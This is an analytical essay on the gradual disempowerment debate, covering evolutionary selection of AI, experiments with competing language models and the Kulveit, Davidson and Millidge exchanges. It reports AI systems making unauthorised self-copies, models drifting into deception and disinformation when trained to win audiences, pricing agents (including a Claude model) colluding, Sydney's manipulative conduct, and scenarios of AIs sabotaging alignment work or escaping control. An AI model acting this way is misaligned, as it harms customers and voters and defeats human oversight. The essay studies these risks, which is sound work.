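This bears on Boudry and Friederich's reply to the worry about deception. They argue that an agent that hides its selfishness from its breeders must already have been selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. But the agents in the calculation merely happen to fail where nobody is looking, without hiding anything, and selection then makes such agents more common. Boudry and Friederich also ask why designers would not notice such a trait building up over many generations and select against it. Whether designers would notice depends on how good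 their tests are.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels took up the dispute in *Evolvable AI*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without people directing it. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry welcomed the distinction but thought ecosystem scenarios were further off than the three suggested.

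In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that breeding can fail too, because people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and such tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or exploited weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorised copies. They concede that this ability is not yet a result of evolution. It removes a practical obstacle to the ecosystem scenario, but an agent that can copy itself still needs somewhere to run and some way to pay for it. According to a summary by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, their main recommendation is that people should keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI.

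People have leverage over AI systems if they control which ones reproduce. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) expects people to keep this control at first, even when AI systems design their successors, because people will decide which systems get computing power. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models what such leverage might achieve. In the model, behaviour that helps people reduces an AI lineage's immediate reproduction, but people can make up for this by restoring systems that have failed or by giving resources to those they favour. Selection can then favour a mixture of helpful and self-directed behaviour.

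The result holds only if people direct their help accurately enough. If they are too inaccurate, selection favours no alignment at all, even among AI systems that cannot restore themselves. The machines would still need people, but this would give people no leverage, because they could not tell which machines were serving them. Butler had assumed that machines would treat people kindly if they needed them.

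### Three kinds of competition

Writers in this debate often use "competition" for three different contests, which the example of two freight companies can illustrate. At first, people own and run both companies and compete using AI dispatchers as tools, each company buying one because the other has one. Later, AI systems run both companies, sign the contracts and choose the suppliers, while the owners receive dividends. Later still, a dispatcher rents computers with money it has earned and copies itself onto them, and the copies that are hardest to delete become the most common.

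Competition between human owners is much older than AI. The professor in *Erewhon* described it, and Dafoe explained how it could limit the choices of whole states. The gradual disempowerment argument depends on this competition, because without it, it is hard to see why people would keep handing over decisions once they had begun to worry. Hendrycks's historical evidence also concerns competition between humans. IBM's chess program Deep Blue followed explicit rules that people could inspect, while later systems learned for themselves and became harder to understand. Developers accepted this because the new methods performed better, not because the programs were struggling to survive.

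Moravec had already written about competition between AI-run organisations, and the production web depends on it. A milder version of gradual disempowerment requires only competition between human-owned companies, which is enough to stop the corporate board in the 80,000 Hours scenario from overruling its AI systems. AI-run organisations are necessary for the stronger claim that people no longer matter even as buyers, sellers and employees.

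Bostrom's 2004 paper and the most alarming parts of Hendrycks describe agents competing for their own survival. The conclusion that agents will be selfish follows most easily in this case, because nobody is selecting them for anything else. But gradual disempowerment does not require this kind of competition. If agents were already multiplying against their developers' wishes, people would have lost control of them more directly, and the scenario would be closer to a takeover.

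Competition for markets between organisations that need no people, and between agents that can keep themselves running, has so far existed only in writing, so researchers have had to simulate it.

### Experiments with competing models

In October 2025 Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University published *Moloch's Bargain*, which tests what happens to language models trained to win over an audience. In three simulated settings, two small open models wrote sales pitches, election statements or social media posts. Another language model played the customers, voters or readers, taking on a range of personas and choosing between competing messages. El and Zou then trained the two models on the winning messages and, in one method, also on the audience's reasons for its choices.

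| Setting | Gain from training | Rise in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3 per cent more sales | 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9 per cent more votes | 22.3 per cent more disinformation, 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5 per cent more engagement | 188.6 per cent more disinformation, 16.3 per cent more encouragement of harmful behaviour |

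These headline results varied with the model and training method. The percentages are relative to the untrained models, so the largest may partly reflect a low starting point. Still, the harm appeared even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The experiment reproduces Christiano's example of Bob and Alice in a laboratory, and a company that saw only its sales figures would have no reason to undo the training.

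The study is weaker evidence about competition than its title suggests. The training rewarded whatever the audience preferred, and a monopolist could tune a model on the same reactions. Isolating the effect of rivalry would require comparing models trained with rivals to models trained without rivals to please the same audience. The researchers also decided what to keep, so the models did not compete for their own survival. This makes the experiment a breeder scenario, in which selecting for audience approval also produced something the breeder had not selected for.

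Simulated markets show that agents may also stop competing. In a 2024 study, the economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had pricing agents built on GPT-4 sell rival products over hundreds of rounds. The agents soon settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions considerably affected how far above that level the prices were. In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, reported on a simulation in which models ran rival vending machines with instructions to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its competitors, which agreed and raised theirs.

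Collusion weakens the idea that competition will force AI companies to pursue only efficiency, since companies in a cartel face less competitive pressure. Their customers still lose out because they pay higher prices. Collusion also complicates Critch's suggestion of reducing competitive pressure to a more tolerable level, since companies that reduce it among themselves may keep the benefit for themselves.

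Some evidence also comes from real markets. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in about 2017. In areas with only two stations, profit margins rose by more than a quarter when both appeared to have adopted the software, but not when only one had. The researchers had to infer adoption from changes in how stations set prices. The software was also far simpler than a language model, and people still owned the stations and bought the petrol.

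In stranger cases, the need for people limited the harm. Alexander recalled two pricing programs that raised the price of a book on fly genetics to more than $20 million, which did no great harm because somebody would have had to buy it. Critch and Russell describe the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms from many companies cut the value of the American stock market by more than a trillion dollars in minutes. People were able to reverse the damage afterwards.

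Simulations leave out most of what would remove such a limit. Simulated voters only choose between two statements. They cannot remember a lie, tell their neighbours or vote differently next time, as real voters can. A vending agent cannot spend its profits on lobbying, and it has no mine or power station that would let it operate without suppliers. The experiments are therefore relevant to the early steps of the production web, where companies adopt AI that wins in competition and accept its side effects, but they offer hardly any evidence that the loop would close.

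### Companies and states before AI

A sceptic can accept all these results and still see them as ordinary business. People deceived customers and fixed prices long before language models existed, and states sacrificed their citizens to rivalry with other states. Critch and Russell use the oil and tobacco industries to show that an industry built by people can become very difficult to restrain. But societies have lived with both industries for more than a century, while most people have become richer and live longer. On this view, AI would speed up a familiar problem, and familiar remedies such as courts, unions and regulators would have to work faster too.

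The reply is that these companies and states behaved badly while they still needed people. Hendrycks notes in passing that selfish humans depend on other humans to achieve their goals, and that AI systems might eventually not. A general who wanted a war had to find soldiers. An oil company that bribed officials still had to employ engineers, who might resign, and sell petrol to the public it harmed.

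The tobacco industry shows how such dependence can matter. In the late 1980s and early 1990s Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm working for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, secretly copied thousands of pages of the company's internal documents. They became public in 1994 and showed that people in the company had known for decades that nicotine was addictive. In 1998 the largest manufacturers agreed to pay American states more than 200 billion dollars over 25 years. A fully automated tobacco company would have no paralegal to copy its files. But it would probably keep far more complete records, and a court that could still enforce its orders might learn more from them than from the documents Williams copied.

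## 2025: the gradual disempowerment paper and its claim about dependence on people

Merrell Williams could copy a tobacco company's files because its lawyers needed people to handle them. In January 2025 Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud published *Gradual Disempowerment*. They treat this kind of dependence as a main reason that large institutions serve people at all, and argue that AI could remove it even if no machine ever tries to seize power. They presented a shorter, peer-reviewed version, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), at a machine learning conference that July.

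The argument consists of six claims:

1. Economies, states and other large systems are at present fairly well aligned with what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
2. People keep them aligned explicitly, through acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems rely on human work and thought.
3. As the systems rely less on people, both kinds of alignment weaken.
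4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems influence one another, so misalignment in one can aggravate it in the others.
6. If they drift far enough together, people may become unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive.

Christiano had already described machines that pursue bad measures too well, and Bostrom had mentioned rich agents who use political influence to remove poorer people's protections. Neither had asked why people had those protections in the first place, which the claim about implicit alignment explains.

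### Explicit and implicit alignment

Passengers can steer a town's bus company explicitly by voting for a councillor who promises a night service, or by not buying tickets until the buses run on time. But the company also suits the town in ways that nobody campaigned for. Its drivers live there, so they notice when a new timetable strands the hospital cleaners at midnight, and the manager listens because drivers are hard to replace. If the company buys driverless buses, the cleaners can still vote, but they lose the drivers' help, which they may not have known about.

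Kulveit and colleagues think implicit alignment is hard to notice because nobody has seen a society without it. Every government so far has needed human officials, and every large company has needed human staff. People also tend to credit explicit acts with what dependence achieves. A strike works only if the employer cannot do without the strikers, and a boycott works only if the boycotters have money that the company wants. This is partly why automation would weaken both explicit and implicit alignment.

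Institutions have always depended on people, so the effects of that dependence are hard to study. The nearest evidence comes from rentier states, which can partly do without their citizens' work and taxes.

The bus drivers protect the cleaners in two ways, which the term "implicit alignment" does not distinguish. They have leverage, because they could refuse to drive, and judgement, because they care whether the cleaners get home. Krueger drew on both when he told Henri Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*, that human decision-making inside companies and governments keeps them somewhat aligned, and that these institutions' need for people seems "pretty load-bearing". The difference affects the remedy. A software dispatcher trained to look after stranded passengers could replace some of the drivers' judgement, and might do better than a tired manager, but it could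 not give the town back the drivers' power to stop the buses.

Being needed does not guarantee decent treatment. Cotton planters in the American South needed enslaved workers and treated them appallingly, which counts against Duvenaud's remark to 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". His fuller claim withstands this objection better. He argues that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because freedom, private property and self-determination turned out to be best for growth. This implies that people were safe only to the extent that states needed things people do best when they are free, such as inventing and trading.

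Duvenaud also thinks people's control over their governments is already very weak. This is compatible with the claim that states are fairly well aligned, because a state can serve people without obeying them, as long as serving them makes it strong. The same point can be used to reply to Heystee, who thinks technology is already out of control, since people who never had much control could still have a good deal to lose.

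### The economy

In the United States, labour receives about 60 per cent of output and consumers make about 70 per cent of spending. Companies pay people because they need the work, people spend the pay on what they want, and companies that want the money have to supply it. The economy produces bread and haircuts this way without anyone having to plan it. If AI does the work, the pay goes to whoever owns the AI, and a growing share of spending may go on what automated companies need, such as chips and power stations. Critch's production web is the extreme case, in which companies no longer need human customers either.

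Economists usually reply that earlier machines also eliminated jobs and other jobs appeared. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines replaced people only in particular tasks. A weaver who lost work to a power loom could mind the loom or learn bookkeeping, because looms could do neither. On the paper's website, they expect AI to offer more competitive alternatives to people in almost every role, including decision-making, art and companionship. A displaced worker could then retrain for a new job and find that AI had already learned it. Leontief had made much the same argument with his horses, but the range of work that machines can do has changed since then.

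A subtler reply relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Duvenaud accepts that people would in principle always be employable at some wage, but he thinks employing them could be more trouble than their work is worth. Suppose an AI system can check a set of accounts for 2 dollars. A company would then pay a person at most 2 dollars for the same job. If correcting the person's mistakes and waiting for the result cost the company 3 dollars, it would not accept the work even for free. Duvenaud compares this to employing twelve-year-olds, whom few businesses would want at a dollar an hour even if the law allowed it.

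He also expects competition to overcome affection. Everybody might prefer to keep people in important jobs, but a hospital that let a human surgeon operate when a machine was safer would look reckless. Investors would see little reason to pay for universities if they expected graduates to earn less than machines. People would then be less capable, which would confirm the investors' forecast.

Workers might get no warning from their pay, because a figure in the paper shows wages rising as automation proceeds and then collapsing. Suppose a pair of boots takes ten operations of an hour each, so an hour of labour produces a tenth of a pair. Machines then take over nine of the operations at almost no cost. A person still has to do the last one, so each hour of labour now completes a whole pair. If employers compete for workers, the hourly wage can rise almost tenfold, from a tenth of a pair to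 nearly one pair. Then a machine becomes able to do the last operation for the price of a hundredth of a pair. No employer will pay a person more than that for an hour's work, so the wage falls by about 99 per cent, to a tenth of its original level.

The wage rise depends on employers wanting many more boots. Otherwise, workers from the other nine operations would crowd into the last one and bid down the wage. Still, the example shows that high wages are weak evidence that workers are safe. Leontief had made the same point about output per worker by comparing workers to farm horses, since output per horse is highest just before the farmer sells the last one. Tracking how many of the operations still require a person would be more informative, though that is harder to measure than pay.

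### Losing a share and losing a living

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people lose their share of economic influence but stay well off, so the change could easily look like success. In absolute disempowerment, they lose the means to meet basic needs.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and 60 of them go to ordinary people. If the economy grows tenfold while their share falls from 60 to 10 per cent, they receive 100 units, two-thirds more than before. Most people would probably call this progress, and it would be progress in access to food, medicine and entertainment.

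Land is different, because nobody can make much more of it. If its price rises in step with the economy, it costs ten times as much, and people's 100 units buy only as much land as 10 units did before, a sixth of what they could once afford. Scarcity thus turns relative disempowerment into absolute disempowerment, as it did for Moravec's humans when robot industries outbid them for space. In Rob Wiblin's extracts from the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud says that the short run will probably be very good for the average person, and that the frightening period comes later, when the machine economy has doubled often enough to make some basic resource scarce again.

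Landowners would be in a better position, and Duvenaud concedes that he has no decisive argument that humans would fail to keep some small rent forever. He points to the English aristocracy, who had land and political connections when the Industrial Revolution began but mostly failed to share in the new wealth. The example supports relative disempowerment fairly well but not absolute disempowerment, since the Dukes of Westminster still own much of Mayfair and Belgravia and are among the richest people in Britain. Declining aristocrats also had a state that kept enforcing property law.

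### The state

Governments have depended on their people for taxes, soldiers and officials, and AI could supply substitutes for all three. A state that taxes wages loses revenue when its citizens are ill, unschooled or in revolt. The authors write on their website that a state living mainly on taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that citizens are represented. Arendt had already argued that robot soldiers could let a ruler use force without relying on human support.

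A state's dependence on its officials is easier to overlook. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff and more than 100,000 informers in a country of some sixteen million people. It needed that many people to open letters and listen to telephone calls. Software that could read everything would remove the need for them, and with it the chance that one of them would warn a relative in the opposition.

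A ruler who had such software as well as Arendt's robot soldiers and Wiener's automatic machines would have no large group left to satisfy.

Duvenaud thinks citizens might even become a nuisance to the state. He told 80,000 Hours that people who live on a basic income can get richer only by persuading the government to pay their group more, so many of them would become full-time activists. If the total is fixed, each group can gain only at the expense of others, which gives neighbours a reason to silence one another, though he admits that people might instead succeed in increasing the total. In Wiblin's extracts, he adds that a state in which 30 or 40 per cent of people had so much free time would collapse if it tolerated as much disruption as it does now, so it would restrict their freedom.

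Wiblin saw a tension in the claim that the same people would lose political power and gain the ability to make trouble. Duvenaud replied that this ability is why the government would crack down. But people who can bring down a state have leverage over it, since the state needs them to stay peaceful. How long they keep that leverage depends on the police. Human officers with unemployed brothers among the protesters may refuse to charge, as soldiers have at times refused to fire. So the argument about taxes depends on the argument about soldiers, and it matters which jobs are automated first. If a country automated its offices decades before its police, its citizens would have time to write protections into law while they could still insist on them.

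### Ideas that needed living hosts

In their account of culture, Kulveit and colleagues borrow the idea that beliefs, customs and stories compete to spread, much as organisms do. Until now, beliefs, customs and stories have needed living people to hold them and pass them on. An idea that quickly ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a culture could become. Duvenaud credits this part of the paper to Kulveit.

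His own example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he describes as rejecting violence and sex, but a crusade and the Inquisition played a large part in their disappearance. The Shakers, an American sect that requires celibacy, are a clearer example. They had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and have had only a handful in this century. The limit always left room for serious harm, however, because people crippled by a custom can still pass it on. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for centuries.

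A small model shows what changes when machines can spread ideas too. Suppose the followers of a dangerous diet each recruit 0.3 new followers a year, and on average they give it up or die after two years. Each follower then recruits only 0.6 others, and the diet dies out. Now suppose automated accounts win over another 1,000 people a year, however badly the existing followers are doing. If there are *N* followers, half of them drop out each year, and the number settles where gains equal losses:

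1,000 + 0.3*N* = 0.5*N*, so *N* = 5,000.

The diet now persists, even though it harms people as much as before. No machine has to intend this. Somebody might run the accounts to sell supplements, and then the diet would still depend a little on its followers staying alive to buy them. If the accounts made their money from other machines instead, the diet would no longer depend on its followers even for that.

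Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that the old limit on harmful customs is already weakening, for reasons largely unrelated to AI. Societies are richer, so a bad custom less often destroys the group that practises it. They also increasingly share one global culture, so fewer rival groups remain to replace a failing one. He expects machines to weaken the limit further by producing culture themselves and by talking to one another.

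Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, offers the chatbot persona Sydney as a small-scale case. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat became volatile and manipulative under that name. Journalists and users published the conversations, which became available for training later models, and researchers found that they could easily prompt other companies' models to behave similarly. But people did most of the spreading, because they found Sydney fascinating. The episode shows that a pattern can pass from one model to another through published text, but it is not yet an example of culture that no longer needs human interest.

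Sahoo goes further than the 2025 paper by calling culture the most dangerous of the three systems. People notice when they cannot find work, but if culture changes what they want, they may not feel that they have lost anything. Winner's school board similarly came to define good writing as whatever its software could mark. Sahoo's argument is hard to refute because it counts people's contentment as evidence of the damage. To use it fairly, a critic would need evidence of harm beyond people's own opinions, such as poorer health or fewer friendships.

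Sahoo proposes measuring the loss with an index. It is a weighted average of scores for how far people still make cultural works, choose what circulates and deal with one another, plus a score for diversity. Regulators would review companies when a score fell sharply. Christiano's worry about proxies applies here, because a company that needed a higher score for human choice could pay people to press "approve" on whatever its software had selected.

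### Why one repair can cause another problem

If AI weakened people's influence in only one system, people could use their influence in the others to restore it. For example, voters could tax the companies that had laid them off. Kulveit and colleagues think such repairs tend to move the problem to another system, and their example is the remedy most people would try first.

Suppose a worker earns 40,000 dollars a year and pays 10,000 in tax. AI takes the job, and the government replaces the lost income by taxing AI companies and sending the worker 30,000 dollars a year. The worker has as much to spend as before, but now costs the treasury 30,000 dollars a year instead of bringing in 10,000. The citizen depends on the state for income, the state depends on the companies for revenue, and neither the state nor the companies need the citizen much. The Triple Revolution memorandum left out this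 step when it proposed a guaranteed income in 1964.

"Gradual Disempowerment" predicts that the companies would spend their growing wealth on changing policy and public opinion in favour of further automation, which would make them even richer. The state could also use AI to influence what its citizens think, so people might find it harder to organise against the state or the companies.

All this makes recovery harder, but feedback does not by itself produce a collapse. Suppose people lose 10 points of economic influence, that each point lost in the economy costs them half a point in politics, and that each point lost in politics costs them half a point more in the economy. The economic loss then grows to

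10 ÷ (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 13.3 points

and stops there. If each point lost cost 1.1 points in the other system, the product would be 1.21, which is greater than 1, and the losses would grow until people had nothing left to lose. "Mutually reinforcing" describes both cases. Kulveit and colleagues write that the dynamic *could* become effectively irreversible, and they give no estimate that would tell a reader which case to expect. Some effects would also run the other way, since people who have just lost their jobs may vote in greater numbers and with more anger.

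### An argument without machine aims

"Gradual Disempowerment" does not rely on one of the three supposed additions to the older critique, that AI systems seek power. According to the paper's website, gradual improvement in AI poses a substantial risk "without any coordinated power-seeking". A bus company can dismiss its drivers without software that has ambitions, and the treasury in the example needs only a tax form. The competition in the argument is also mostly the familiar kind, between companies and states that people own or govern. Decision-makers who resist the pressure to replace people will, on this argument, eventually lose their places to others who do not. Most of what is new in the paper must therefore come from its claim about dependence.

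When Duvenaud discusses culture, he does return to something like machine aims, describing machines as becoming more like agents, with their own beliefs and point of view. The diet model shows that his argument does not need this, because accounts that merely repeat what spreads would have the same effect.

Because the argument doesn't depend on machines having aims of their own, though, it faces an objection that takeover stories avoid. If everybody has an AI system that serves them faithfully, those systems should warn people about their disempowerment and help them prevent it. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope. He told 80,000 Hours that AI would strengthen harmful incentives but also improve people's ability to see what is happening and coordinate, and that it isn't clear which effect will be stronger.

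He gives two reasons why good advice might fail. People may all see a disaster coming and still be unable to agree on how to stop it, as can happen when a world war is approaching. Governments also may not allow citizens to have AI that is truly on their side. No government wants its people to have expert help building bombs, and it may feel the same about expert help organising a protest. Officials could end up with AI that does whatever they ask while everyone else has a restricted version.

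That second reason is plausible, but it changes the argument. It describes officials using AI to keep power from other people, which is a very old danger, and the officials themselves would still have power. For humanity as a whole to lose influence, the officials would also have to lose control to competition or to the systems they rely on. That could happen if politicians gradually come to pass on whatever their AI advisers recommend, as Duvenaud expects, and stop being able to judge the advice.

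### What the authors cite

In their discussion of related work, Kulveit and colleagues credit Bostrom, Christiano, Critch, Dafoe, and the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who studied what AI could do to wages and inequality. They do not discuss Butler, Ellul, Winner or Wiener, and their reference list includes none of these four, nor Arendt. It does include older social thought, such as work by the media theorist Marshall McLuhan and the sociologists Anthony Giddens and Charles Tilly.

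Little can be inferred from these omissions, because a reference list records what authors chose to cite, and ideas often travel through intermediaries. Two works on the list draw on the missing writers. Dafoe's 2015 article on technological determinism discusses Winner's work, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) quotes Wiener's warning about putting the wrong purpose into a machine. The authors also contrasted their argument with sudden takeover, the scenario most familiar to AI safety researchers, and did not claim to be the first to fear dependence on machines.

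The omission still weakens the paper. Ellul and Winner mostly share a theme with it, but Wiener, writing about strikes, and Arendt, writing about soldiers, had already worked out steps of its argument. Discussing either would have shown readers that earlier forecasts about machines replacing people got the timing wrong, and the authors would have had to explain why theirs should do better.

### The case in 2026

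In interviews with Mattila in April and June 2026, Krueger put the argument more starkly, summing up the pressure on companies and countries as "adopt or die". He argued that those who hand more decisions to AI grow richer only by doing so, which means they own the money but AI determines how to spend it. Mattila objected that about a billion people live in deep poverty with little modern technology, and that countries such as North Korea cut themselves off deliberately. Krueger answered that whoever does without AI becomes an easy target for those who have it. This is Dafoe's account of military and economic competition applied to AI.

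Krueger's argument about money leaves out a step. Millions of people let fund managers invest their pensions and could not name a single company they own shares in, yet they receive the pension and can move it elsewhere. Delegation becomes disempowerment only when owners can no longer take the decision back or tell whether they should. Krueger would probably say that competition leads to this, but that claim needs its own support.

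He also combines the gradual argument with faster ones. He expects AI to surpass people within about four years and robots to do so within perhaps four more, and he thinks human extinction is more likely than not on the present course. In the future Duvenaud considers most likely, people lose influence slowly until much of the military is automated, and then a coup or some other sudden event completes the process. According to Wiblin's summary, Duvenaud puts the chance that much of what humanity values will have been destroyed by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent. Neither author, then, expects disempowerment to be entirely gradual. They use the purely gradual scenario to show that preventing a takeover would not be enough.

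The paper starts from systems that are fairly well aligned. Krueger, one of its co-authors, describes a world already full of corruption, coercion and failures to cooperate in *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, and he expects AI to make these problems worse. If he is right, people have less to lose than the paper suggests, but they also start from a weaker position.

In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, published in February 2026, Kulveit complains that economists tend to model a world with artificial general intelligence (AI that can do what people can across the board) as if some quantities would change but the structure of society would not. He grants that this assumption mostly worked for earlier technologies, even though technologists expected free information and instant communication to transform everything. He thinks it will fail this time,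 and that most of the resulting models are irrelevant or misleading. This concession is awkward for him, because Leontief also believed that the old rules about jobs were about to stop working, and employment kept growing.

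## 2025 and 2026: the dispute over whether lost wages mean lost power

At least one economist has reached a drastic conclusion about wages, although Kulveit accuses economists of assuming that little will change. Restrepo (2025), at Yale, modelled an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. In the long run in his model, growth comes from adding computing power, a person's wage settles at the cost of the computing power that could do the same work, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero.

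People could still earn something in this model. Suppose workers earn 60 units out of an output of 100, and output then grows a thousandfold while their earnings stay at 60. They can buy what they bought before, but their share of output has fallen to 0.06 per cent, and a general strike would reduce output by about that much. They have lost the leverage that came from their work. Critics and defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument disagree about whether people would have another source of leverage.

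### Where the income would go

In August 2025 Tom Davidson published rough notes titled *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (Davidson, 2025). He accepts that wages will disappear, but not that this will cost humanity its economic power. If AI systems earn nothing, all income comes from capital, and people own the capital. When the owner of a delivery company replaces its drivers with robots, he keeps the money he used to pay them. The drivers are worse off, but people as a whole receive the same share of income as before.

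Even if AI systems earned wages, they might not earn much. Their makers can run more copies as fast as they can build computers, so competition among the copies could push AI wages down to the cost of running them. If that didn't happen, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. Davidson therefore expects economic power to become concentrated in a small number of people, which he regards as a serious danger but a different one from gradual disempowerment.

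Davidson argues similarly about the state. A government that no longer needs its citizens' work may neglect them, but its top officials would keep their formal authority. Few countries and companies lead in AI, so a few dozen people would be in charge, and if their AI systems were aligned, they could get truthful advice about where their rivalry was heading. Davidson cannot see how these presidents and company heads would lose their power too. At worst, they could stay in a bunker while their AI delegates competed for them, then come out and control whatever the delegates had won.

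Davidson finds the argument most convincing in versions that either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people in control. He guesses that scenarios in which everybody loses power even though alignment is solved are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Davidson thinks the distinctive version requires partly misaligned AI, which does not seek power but doesn't quite serve its owners either, like the systems in Part I of Christiano's post. He doubts that this condition would last. While society drifted for years, people could set millions of AIs to work on alignment research. If these AIs were aligned well enough to make an honest attempt, each generation would improve the next. If they sabotaged the work, people would face a takeover. Shulman made much the same objection to Christiano in 2019.

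Davidson then tried to argue the other side. In his scenario, about twenty companies develop advanced AI and hundreds more adapt and sell it. Customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant dangers. People come to think it harmless for an AI to spend some resources on its own preferences, and owners who disagree use less AI and fall behind. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete must use AI that diverts more than 99 per cent of the proceeds to its own purposes. Countries cannot agree to stop, because each would have to let a rival's unverified AI inspect how it had trained its own systems. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected. He still thought it unlikely, partly because radical cultural change often happens as older generations die, and he expects people in this future to live very long lives.

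Davidson also conceded that culture has so far had to keep people productive and alive, and that losing this constraint is a real source of risk, though he expects people with money to go on deciding which culture sells. He accepted too that, although a coup has to be planned, an elite could end up with nearly all the power unintentionally, by letting markets and competition take their course. A finance minister might contribute to this, for example, by leaving the tax code unchanged.

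### Kings who own things in name

Kulveit had criticized replies of this kind before Davidson wrote his. In a February 2025 essay, he compared them to a shell game, because when people hear that one system may stop serving them, they look to another to keep it in line. Davidson's tax on AI wages fits this pattern, because it protects people only while the government serves their interests. But the criticism holds only if nothing keeps any of the systems serving people, and Davidson does say what he thinks would. He expects aligned AI to give truthful advice to people who still have money and formal authority.

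In a reply in the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit thinks income could arrive in people's names while they had very little influence over how it was earned or used. Kulveit compares this to British taxes, which His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects in the King's name. In the thirteenth century, when that office's predecessors collected customs, the king had a large say in what people paid and could spend the money, but the present King has hardly any say in either.

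He also rejects the idea of a few dozen people controlling states and companies. He writes that the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than they control it. He expects a government's AI systems to be aligned with the government as an institution, in which case ministers would end up approving whatever the systems proposed. If the systems obeyed the president personally, the country would be on its way to a dictatorship, which he expects officials and citizens to resist. Davidson asks why ministers would not foresee losing control to the systems and change the systems' goals. He also asks why AI that served the state would not pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people.

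Part of this disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit says his argument does not need misaligned AI if an aligned AI is one that does what its developer wants and approves of, and settles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He would agree with Davidson that the argument needs misaligned AI if "aligned" meant carrying out what humanity as a whole would want after reflection. Davidson replied that he too had the first, weaker meaning in mind, and that even then he worried much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

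Another commenter pointed out that kings, an example Duvenaud also uses in Wiblin's extracts from their interview, did not lose power quietly. Charles I of England fought Parliament and was executed, James II was deposed, and Louis XVI was guillotined. Later British kings gave up most of their remaining power knowing what had happened to the others. On this reading, the history of monarchy looks more like a takeover followed by surrenders than a gradual loss of power.

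The same commenter thought that ideas had played some part, since kings and aristocrats read writers who argued for limiting their power. Kulveit also gives culture a role, objecting that Davidson treats people's wants as fixed when culture largely forms them. He adds that poor people can influence rich ones. His example is anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan, which affect what Elon Musk thinks even though he is more than ten million times richer. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that produce culture. Ownership is a weak safeguard, because the owner of a clickbait company, for example, wants clicks.

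The commenter's better reply was that AI would make witty, entertaining work cheap to produce. On this account, Louis XVI's court tolerated Voltaire's opinions because hardly any of his opponents were as witty. Even if groups that favoured human control paid for only 1 per cent of the AI systems producing articles and films, their work might be about as entertaining as everyone else's, and people could choose the version they liked. Rich producers would then find it harder to drown out poor ones.

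Davidson and Kulveit also disagreed about property. Kulveit argued that people who live on investments or redistributed taxes rely more heavily on the state to enforce their rights. Davidson asked how that could be, since property already depends on the state completely. A commenter replied on Kulveit's behalf that the law protects a worker's savings and a pensioner's pension equally well until somebody breaks or changes it, but a worker who then loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve.

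### Why owners might fall behind

To support his doubts about ownership, Kulveit cites *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Millidge, 2024). Beren Millidge asks why landed aristocrats, who began the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the political system, lost their dominance within one or two centuries. Duvenaud makes the same comparison in his remark about English aristocrats, but Millidge explains how their decline might have happened.

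One explanation is that the most valuable kind of capital changed. Railways and steel mills grew much faster than farm rents. A duke who bought a small stake in everything available, as an index fund does today, would still have missed much of the growth, because it came from new firms in which he had no chance to invest. The commenter who answered for Kulveit observed that in 2025 most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

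Another explanation is that owners cannot charge for value they don't know about. Suppose a field earns a tenant farmer 100 pounds a year above what he needs to live. The landlord knows farming, so he charges nearly 100 pounds in rent. Then a manufacturer wants the field for a mill that will earn 1,000 pounds. The landlord doesn't know what a mill can earn, so he asks for only 150 pounds. The manufacturer keeps the other 850 and uses it to build another mill. Millidge expects AI systems to accumulate wealth from human owners in a similar way, because a fast-changing economy would be much harder for the owners to understand.

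Owners also have less control than their shares suggest. An investor with stakes in hundreds of companies knows and cares less about each business than its managers do, and can usually do little more than prevent the worst abuses. If AI systems were the managers, people might lose practical control long before they lost ownership.

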